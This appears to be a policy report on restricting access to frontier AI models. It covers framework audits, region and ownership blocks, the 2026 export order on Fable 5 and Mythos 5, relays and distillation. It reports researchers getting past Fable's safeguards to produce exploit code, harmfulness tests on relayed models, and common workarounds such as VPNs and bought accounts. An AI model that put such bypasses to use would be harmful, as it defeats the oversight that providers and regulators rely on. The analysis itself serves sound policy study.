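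Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for risk treatment, which covers precautions against theft and misuse, was 21%. The reviewers calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion, so closing much of the shortfall wouldn't require new ideas.

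Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. This matters for access control because many failures occur when an existing rule isn't followed. A company may well have a policy of removing contractors' access on their last day, but someone outside the responsible team needs to check that this happens by comparing the list of open accounts with the list of current contractors.

The frameworks are often vague about what a company will do. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and many promises to develop a precaution later. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This gives the promises some force, but it may also encourage companies to promise less, since a vague commitment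 is hard to break.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and their actual security could be better or worse. A company with excellent controls might keep the details private to avoid helping attackers, while another could publish an impressive policy and ignore it. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, which is the main reason for independent checks.

Anthropic's reports show both the value and the limits of a company checking itself. Anthropic found the eleven-month gap in its filters and disclosed it, partly, it says, to prompt other developers to look for the same failure. But its own processes had missed the problem for most of a year. The Next Web noted in September 2026 that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so.

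An auditor could test access controls without publishing anything that would help a thief. For example, it could pick 50 contractors whose work ended in the past year and check when each lost access, or try to reach an unreleased model from an account that shouldn't have access. The developer could then publish the number of failures and how long they lasted, and keep the names of suppliers and systems private.

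## Restricting access by country and nationality

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it serves, and Anthropic's terms prohibit the use of its models in certain regions. A region block denies service to users in certain countries, or to companies owned from them. A provider can base the block on where the user is, where the user opened the account, or who owns the user's company. A nationality ban is a separate rule, based on which nationality the user holds. The provider needs different evidence for each of these criteria.

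### What a provider can check

A provider can check where a user is by looking up their IP address, the number its servers send the reply to. Databases match most addresses to a country, so the check can run automatically on every request. But the address belongs to the last computer the request passed through, which may be far from the user. A virtual private network (VPN) sends its customers' traffic through a server in another country, and a relay hides its customers' locations similarly. An IP check can therefore block people who make no effort to hide their location, but the provider learns little from it about where anyone else is.

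An account's country is the one its owner gave or proved at sign-up, for example with a phone number, a bank card or an identity document. People opening accounts for early versions of ChatGPT needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024, *Where there's a will there's a way*). Sellers soon offered phone numbers and approved accounts to people in blocked countries. A foreign phone number is harder to get than a VPN, but a provider that checks it only at sign-up won't notice if the owner later moves abroad or sells the account.

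A provider can look up a company's owners in official registers, but these may show only the immediate shareholder, so the provider then has to find out who owns that shareholder, and so on. Suppose a firm in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software business in Dublin. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing firm 36% of the Dublin business, but the Beijing firm controls the business if the test is who holds the majority at each step. A rule about indirect ownership has to specify which method applies. The evidence of ownership is usually good for listed companies, but for a private company with several layers of owners, the provider may have little evidence beyond the applicant's own statements.

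Nothing in a request reveals the user's nationality. A passport proves it, but a driving licence, which Anthropic accepts in its identity checks, generally doesn't. US export rules treat foreigners with permanent residence in the United States like citizens, so a provider that relied on passports alone would wrongly refuse a Brazilian with permanent US residence. The rules also count companies incorporated abroad as foreign, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

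Each rule can keep out someone the others would let in. The table assumes that the provider doesn't serve mainland China or Hong Kong, and that the nationality rule is like the one the US government imposed in June 2026.

| User | Location rule | Account rule | Ownership rule | Nationality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American visiting Shanghai, on a US employer's account | Refuse | Admit | Admit | Admit |
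| An American in Ohio, on a personal account opened in Hong Kong | Admit | Refuse | No company to check | Admit |
| An American in New York, on the account of a Chinese firm's US subsidiary | Admit | Admit | Refuse | Admit |
| A Canadian in Toronto, on a US employer's account | Admit | Admit | Admit | Refuse |

### OpenAI's 2024 block

Until the summer of 2024, developers in China could use OpenAI's models through the API, even though China blocked the ChatGPT app and OpenAI didn't officially serve the country. *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* relays a report that OpenAI had enforced its limits only lightly.

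In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers that from July 9 it would block API traffic from countries it didn't support. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them. OpenAI gave no specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese AI developers, promptly encouraged affected customers to switch to their own products.

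Location signals can be hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received OpenAI's warning and wanted to comply, but couldn't tell which of several API keys was responsible. After repeated inquiries, OpenAI's support team said the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. The apparent source was a small program that handled about 5% of the developer's traffic and ran on Cloudflare, which has servers all over the world. Cloudflare usually runs such programs close to the people using them, so the signal might have meant that one of the developer's customers was in Hong Kong, or only that a server was.

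The 2024 block concerned where requests came from. A Chinese company with an office in Singapore could still send its requests from there.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic barred any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions from using its services. The rule applies wherever the entity operates, according to RTÉ. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from restricted regions had continued to use Anthropic's services through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that could be affected, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

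Anthropic mainly argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried that such companies would use Claude to build tools for foreign militaries, or to speed up their own AI development through distillation. An ownership rule fits these concerns better than a location rule, because a parent company can direct a subsidiary in Singapore as easily as one at home.

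The 50% ownership threshold is simple, but it can miss companies controlled by a minority shareholder. An investor with 45% of the shares may control a company if the other shareholders are small or hold shares with fewer votes. Enforcement is also difficult, since Anthropic's published list of verification requirements doesn't mention owners. The rule probably works best against large, well-known groups. For obscure ones, it may mainly give Anthropic clear grounds for closing an account once it learns who the owner is.

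Anthropic's rule depends on who owns a company, not on the nationality of its employees, so a Chinese citizen working for a German manufacturer can use Claude and an American working for ByteDance can't. Nine months later, the US government ordered Anthropic to apply a rule based on nationality.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

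On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that it covered the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal charges if Anthropic didn't comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

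Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

With several weeks to prepare, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving some Americans. It could have required users to provide a US passport or proof of US permanent residence. But this would have been a huge undertaking for models that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose 100 million foreigners tried to use a model and the check wrongly admitted one in a thousand. Anthropic would then have given 100,000 people access without the required licence.

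The shutdown also affected organisations that the US government had little reason to fear. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models, sued the government. Its development team includes Canadians working from Canada.

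On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list included federal agencies as well as companies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

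Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. One likely reason is that the government could name the organisations that would use Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public. Access to Mythos 5 now depended more on a user's employer than on their nationality, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use it when an American engineer at an unapproved one couldn't.

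Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. He confirmed in a letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide either model. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Anthropic had pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future releases.

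Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, first on Anthropic's own services. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved US organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about access for its other partners, including those abroad, even though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The administration feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and access the underlying model's hacking abilities. It also accused Anthropic of failing to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

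Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other companies' public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if a flaw this small justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

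These were Anthropic's own tests, and it had a strong commercial interest in the result. But even if the government was right about the danger, nationality was a poor guide to who posed it. An American criminal could have used the same technique, while most of the foreigners the order excluded had no interest in hacking. Anthropic responded to the report by training a new filter that applies to all users, regardless of nationality. It says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

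The government may have chosen a nationality rule because export controls let the Commerce Department restrict what foreigners receive, but give it no obvious way to stop Americans using an American product at home.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, collected reactions from outside the company. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the administration was trying to punish Anthropic or had taken national security to an extreme. He found it absurd that it wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect the government to believe it.

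### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner there. The law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which allows the Commerce Department to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

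The second ground seems too narrow to justify an order that applied to Canadians and the British. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner.

A person who uses a model remotely may not receive any controlled technology at all, because they see the model's answers but not its weights or code. The Commerce Department's export bureau concluded in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers don't think the bureau already has that power.

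An essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that the government could base a defence on distillation. If a customer can use a model's answers to train a copy, giving access might be equivalent to handing over the technology. The essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it. The distillation argument also fits a customer who collects millions of answers much better than one who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

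The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the further possibility that an individual answer might count as controlled technology, for example if it explains how to make a component that already needs an export licence. This would avoid the question of whether access is an export, because the user clearly receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make.

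No court has settled the matter. Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Members of the House of Representatives had raised questions about the order in a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, testified that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

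Under the existing rules, the case against the order looks stronger. But a developer facing criminal charges will probably comply before challenging the order, so the government could use such a letter again without winning the legal argument. Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach, in which the bureau would publish the technical thresholds that determine which models are controlled.

### What a nationality rule would require of customers

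If a bank's employees use a model through an internal assistant, only the bank can find out which of them are foreign.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* sets out what customers should review. A bank, for example, would first have to find every program that calls the restricted model, including products it buys from other companies. Some programs automatically switch to the newest model, so the bank might be using the restricted model without having chosen it. The bank would then have to identify which employees and contractors could reach the model, directly or indirectly, and establish their nationality and residence status.

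The bank could then block its foreign staff or send their requests to an unrestricted model. Separate projects and API keys would make this easier. The bank would also have to check what happens when a model is busy or unavailable, since a program might switch to another one automatically. The law firm recommends keeping records of when access stopped and which model replaced it. The replacement might also need a review, because the bank may have promised its clients that it would process their data in a particular way.

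AI agents and automated programs are harder to classify. Suppose an American employee starts an agent in the evening and a Canadian colleague reads its report the next morning. If the rule covers only access to the model, the Canadian arguably hasn't used it. If each of the model's answers can be controlled technology, as Rozenshtein suggests, giving the Canadian the report might need a licence. Customers would need the government to clarify which interpretation applies before they could design their software.

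The rule would be least practical for services open to the public. An online shop would have to ask customers for proof of nationality before its chatbot could answer their questions, and most shops would choose another model instead. For Legion, obeying the rule would have meant cutting off its own Canadian developers from the models its product depended on.

### Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from April 1, 2023, because of privacy concerns, and the service returned on April 28. The block gave researchers a chance to study what happens when a country suddenly loses access.

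Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity with the change in Austria and France, to cancel out anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. For Italian users who listed an organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%, and the drop lasted two working days.

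The result was less robust than it sounded. The researchers found no significant fall in three broader measures of the same users' activity, and no effect on users who listed no organisation. A year later they replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and had more of their proposed changes accepted. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that took time to fix.

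There is clearer evidence that people tried to get round the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's index of search interest, which runs from 0 to 100. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by nearly 10% on average that week. Neither figure measures how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

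Workarounds also make it harder to measure what a ban does. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian case, points out that the "banned" group includes people who still had access. If losing ChatGPT cuts a user's output by 10%, but three in ten users keep it through a VPN, the average fall will be only 7%. A researcher who ignores the VPNs will therefore underestimate the effect of losing access.

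### Scientists in blocked countries

Bao and colleagues asked whether scientists used ChatGPT less in countries where OpenAI didn't offer it. They couldn't see OpenAI's records, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in scientific abstracts. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained software to tell the two versions apart, which was easier because ChatGPT often used words such as "delve". They then applied the software to preprints, papers that scientists post online before journals publish them. Their sample included about 234,000 preprints in biology and medicine and 106,000 in other fields.

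By August 2023 the software flagged ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% of those from countries with legal access. Some of these were false alarms, since the software also flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's launch. But the false-alarm rates were too low and too similar between the two groups of countries to explain the gap.

The researchers also adjusted for subject and month. Over the full study period, use was 7.9 percentage points higher in blocked countries for biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher for the other fields. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major public rival, neither group of fields showed a significant difference. The gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public at the end of August 2023, so legal Chinese alternatives probably don't explain it.

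Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more, because many of them write in English as a second language. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the blocked countries. The comparison helps, but it assumes that demand was about equal in countries such as China and South Korea. If Chinese demand was much higher, the block could have reduced Chinese use and still left it above South Korea's. The study shows convincingly that the block didn't keep use low, but it doesn't show that the block had no effect.

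### What the studies can show about today's checks

Both studies examined blocks that relied on weak evidence, mainly IP addresses and, for new accounts, phone numbers. They covered periods before OpenAI tightened its API block in July 2024, before Anthropic introduced its ownership rule, and before either company asked users for identity documents. They support the view that location checks don't stop motivated individuals, and VPNs still work the same way. They provide almost no information about how well an ownership rule works.

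How well a block works also depends on how much someone needs to use the model. A scientist who wants to polish an abstract needs only one short conversation and can borrow an account for an afternoon. The same block might still make distilling a model slower and more expensive for a company, because distillation requires a huge number of answers.

A repeat of the preprint study would be hard to interpret today. Newer models may not overuse the same words as early ChatGPT, and scientists in China now have capable local models. A fall in their use of American models might reflect better checks or a preference for other models.

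Developers could produce better evidence from their own records. When a developer introduces a new check in some countries before others, it could compare how many accounts it later traces to blocked users in each group of countries. It could also track what sellers charge for a verified account, since a check that makes access harder should raise the price.

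## Access passed on through cloud platforms and resellers

A region block or identity check applies only to the developer's direct customer. If that customer passes access on to other people, the developer has to rely on the customer to check them. Much of this is legitimate, and cloud platforms, aggregators and companies with AI products couldn't operate without it. Relays also pass on access, but they do it to serve people the developer has refused.

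### What each intermediary can see

Cloud platforms and aggregators check their own customers' accounts, but not the people those customers serve. A business that builds a model into its own product may know its users by name, or may let anyone chat without logging in.

Someone who uses several intermediaries at once is even harder to detect. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the relay services that Chinese laboratories used to copy its models spread their requests across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. In some cases, partners who had noticed the same behaviour on their platforms helped Anthropic confirm who was responsible.

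Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more worrying case. In May 2026, one of the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through US servers and hid the content through a service with a zero-retention arrangement, under which the provider stores none of the conversation. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with such arrangements. Anthropic can't simply abolish these arrangements, because hospitals and law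 firms have good reasons to want them.

A legitimate business can pass strangers' requests to an AI model without knowing it. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) reports that fraudsters hijack badly built support chatbots and use them to answer questions from the fraudsters' own customers. The model's developer sees only the account of the legitimate business, which gets the bill.

Sometimes users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to secretly forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and had presented the answers as Kimi's. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic would not knowingly have given this user access to Claude.

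### What the contracts forbid

The developers' terms prohibit customers from reselling or redistributing API keys (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026). OpenAI also warns that it may suspend anyone who uses or resells its API from an unsupported country. Businesses can still build products on a model and charge for them. For example, an insurer may let its policyholders put questions to a chatbot built on the model, but it may not sell them its API key.

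Other terms limit how customers use a model's output. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, notes that OpenAI restricts customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic similarly restricts this unless it gives permission. Distillation itself isn't illegal, so a developer that catches a customer doing it may have to rely mainly on the contract.

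A contract binds only the people who accept it. Someone who buys access from a relay may have no agreement with the developer, and the relay may have signed up under a false name. The developer can close the relay's account but may have nobody to sue.

Developers also disagree about which customers to exclude. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but US export law doesn't stop their subsidiaries from buying AI services. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies, but not in China or Hong Kong, where it can't enforce its protections.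 In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation.

Anthropic's ownership rule excludes such subsidiaries wherever they operate. A Chinese company's Singapore office may therefore be able to buy one American developer's model openly but get another's only through a relay.

### How relays differ from lawful aggregators

An aggregator and a relay do much the same technical job. Hackaday stresses that the fraud lies in how some services obtain the access they sell, not in relaying itself. According to Qian (2026), who studied the Chinese market, lawful aggregators such as OpenRouter charge standard rates under transparent agreements, while relays exist to evade the developers' restrictions.

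Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test to choose which services to study. They counted a service as a "shadow API" if it sold closed models in restricted regions, used its own credentials or credits rather than the customer's, and didn't disclose how it reached the model. This excludes a service that forwards requests under its own key but publishes where they go. The table shows the other differences they looked for.

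| | Documented channel | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A company whose registration anyone can check | Typically an individual |
| Legal documents | Terms of service and a privacy policy | Often none |
| Regions | Only those the developer permits | Includes blocked regions |
| Payment | Company invoices | Payments to an individual, for example through Alipay or WeChat |

Relay operators buy much of what they need from others. Qian describes a supply chain in which some businesses provide accounts, foreign phone numbers and means of payment, and relay operators combine these into a working service. Other sellers then buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals. Few participants handle more than one or two of these stages. This specialisation makes the trade hard to disrupt, because an operator whose accounts have been closed can buy more. Qian says a replacement relay can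 be running within hours.

Most of the customers Qian describes have ordinary reasons for using a relay. They include students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and companies that use the models in their work. Relays often charge them far less than the developer would, partly because the relays' accounts may depend on free credits, shared subscriptions or stolen cards.

A relay can also keep a copy of every request and answer. In May 2026, Qian could not verify claims that relays were systematically selling these records. In September, Anthropic reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude to use for distillation. It also said that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had set up a relay through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence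 that MiniMax set it up to collect those models' answers. If so, a company can distil Claude from conversations people have during ordinary work, and Anthropic could monitor for suspicious bulk questioning without finding anything unusual in the requests themselves.

### The size of the relay market

There is no reliable count of the people who use relays. The best available figures come from Anthropic, which can see the accounts on its own service, and from Team Cymru, a security company that searched the internet for relay servers.

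In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It linked the accounts to the companies by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and the servers involved. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees, and the timing of MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans.

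The totals average about 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a business customer, so Anthropic had to recognise that many accounts were acting together. It also found a relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic didn't say whether these accounts were among the 24,000. If they were, one network supplied most of the accounts that the three companies used.

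These figures cover only part of the relay market, because they leave out distillation that Anthropic missed and everyone who used a relay for other purposes. They also don't show how many of the answers the companies trained on, or how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, but it published only an outline of the evidence, so outsiders can't check them.

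Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers for some companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
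| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The September counts cover different periods, and the February report didn't give its periods, so readers can't calculate a growth rate from the table. Anthropic may also have become better at finding this activity. Adding up the accounts used by each company could count some twice, because some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

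Team Cymru counted the relay servers by scanning for them. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* reports that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. Almost all of the original 10,867 ran one of two publicly available programs, so the count may miss relays with less recognisable software.

The later figure doesn't mean that the market grew more than sevenfold, since Team Cymru may have found relays that already existed. The number of servers also isn't the number of businesses, because one seller can run many servers and some programmers, according to Qian, have built their own relays to avoid trusting a seller with their data.

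Team Cymru also examined traffic to one group of 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading 81 gigabytes and receiving 1.4 gigabytes.

The researchers could see how much data moved and where it went, but they could not read the requests or answers. They considered the heavy uploads consistent with large-scale automated use but could not tell whether any of it was distillation. Ordinary programming could produce a similar imbalance between uploads and downloads, because a coding assistant often sends whole files and the earlier conversation with each new question. A company collecting training material would probably want longer answers.

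### Whether buyers get the advertised model

A relay's customers see a model's name and an answer, but they can't see which model wrote the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether sellers could be trusted to supply the model they named. They began with papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched other published code for the same server addresses and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Of those papers, 116 had passed peer review.

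Individuals who didn't clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

The researchers tested only three of the 17 services, although Qian's summary gives the impression that they tested them all. They chose popular, publicly accessible services that offered a wide range of models. They compared eight models from each service with the official versions, making 24 comparisons.

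The researchers' main test of a model's identity was fingerprinting, which sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. To check its reliability, they set up their own servers and made some of them give answers from the wrong model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions.

Of the 24 models on sale, 11 (45.83%) failed the test. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from its normal fingerprint. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of 24 genuine models should fail on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. A separate statistical test checked whether the answers followed the same pattern as the official model's. It broadly supported the findings but was less sensitive, and had missed about 19% of the substitutions on the researchers' own servers.

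Some of the apparent substitutions would have saved the seller a lot of money. Two services advertised OpenAI's GPT-5, but their answers most closely resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. In four of the 11 failures, though, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. These sellers may have used whatever access they had, or fingerprinting may have trouble distinguishing closely related models.

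A correct fingerprint didn't guarantee good answers either. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly. The versions from all three services passed the fingerprint test as Gemini 2.5 Flash but answered only about 37% correctly. The researchers suspect that the sellers had reduced or turned off the model's reasoning to save money, but could not confirm it. A service's price did not predict how far its accuracy fell below the official model's.

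The services' models also behaved differently from the official ones when the researchers tried to provoke harmful answers. With one technique, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the services' versions scored about 0.67. With another, one service's GPT-5 mini scored twice as high as the official model, though both scores were very low. A safety researcher who used such a service could therefore publish misleading results about the official model.

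The failure rate may not apply to the other 14 services. It may also not apply to relays today, because the audit ran from September to December 2025 and sellers can change models at any time. Still, the rate suggests that some customers who think they have got round a region block are using a model they could have downloaded legally. Counts of relays may therefore overstate how much access to frontier models they provide.

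### The dispute over enforcement

On April 23, 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused groups based mainly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models on an "industrial scale" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A week earlier, according to ASIS International, a House of Representatives committee had found that Chinese users kept their access through intermediaries even after American developers tightened their controls.

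Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was unimpressed by the government's response of sharing information, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren expects US enforcement to have only a limited effect. Many kinds of customers pay for the relay market, and the records that AI companies use for distillation are a by-product, so stopping a few of those companies would leave most of the demand in place. Uren thinks the June export order on Fable and Mythos probably would have prevented distillation, but only because it effectively stopped everyone from using the models, and the market could adjust to milder measures.

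Uren sees more promise in penalties against particular companies. Anthropic had pointed out that Alibaba does business in the United States and has shares listed in New York. But such penalties could damage relations between the United States and China. Uren cites a Reuters report that the administration had held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

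In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Lawfare, November 2026), Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that the US government has the tools to go after resellers. They describe an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Resellers like these advertise openly and accept payment through WeChat and Alipay.

Businesses that advertise can be found, but American police can't reach those in Beijing, and Qian doubts that the Chinese government is eager to close them. The US authorities could more easily act against servers and accounts in the United States, but they would need to deal with many companies. Team Cymru found its first 10,867 relays on 457 networks, with no provider hosting more than about 11% of them.

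Anthropic's experience supports parts of both arguments. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. But Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because Anthropic's safeguards made the attempt less effective, and its employees switched to models they considered less well protected. As of its September report, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not open to the public. A relay can easily replace a banned account when anyone may sign up, but replacing a vetted organisation would be much harder. Anthropic has since given many more customers access to Mythos, so this advantage may shrink.

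The US government also has to decide which conduct to punish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. At a meeting that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited by The Straits Times. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses Washington of a double standard for defending American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use while calling Chinese training on American models' output an attack.

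A case against a relay that uses stolen cards or API keys avoids much of this argument. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone had trained a model, since using stolen cards or keys is wrong whatever the customers do with the answers. Such enforcement probably won't end the trade, for the reasons Uren gives, but it could make access less reliable for a company that needs millions of answers, while barely affecting a student who needs ten.

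### Rented computing power

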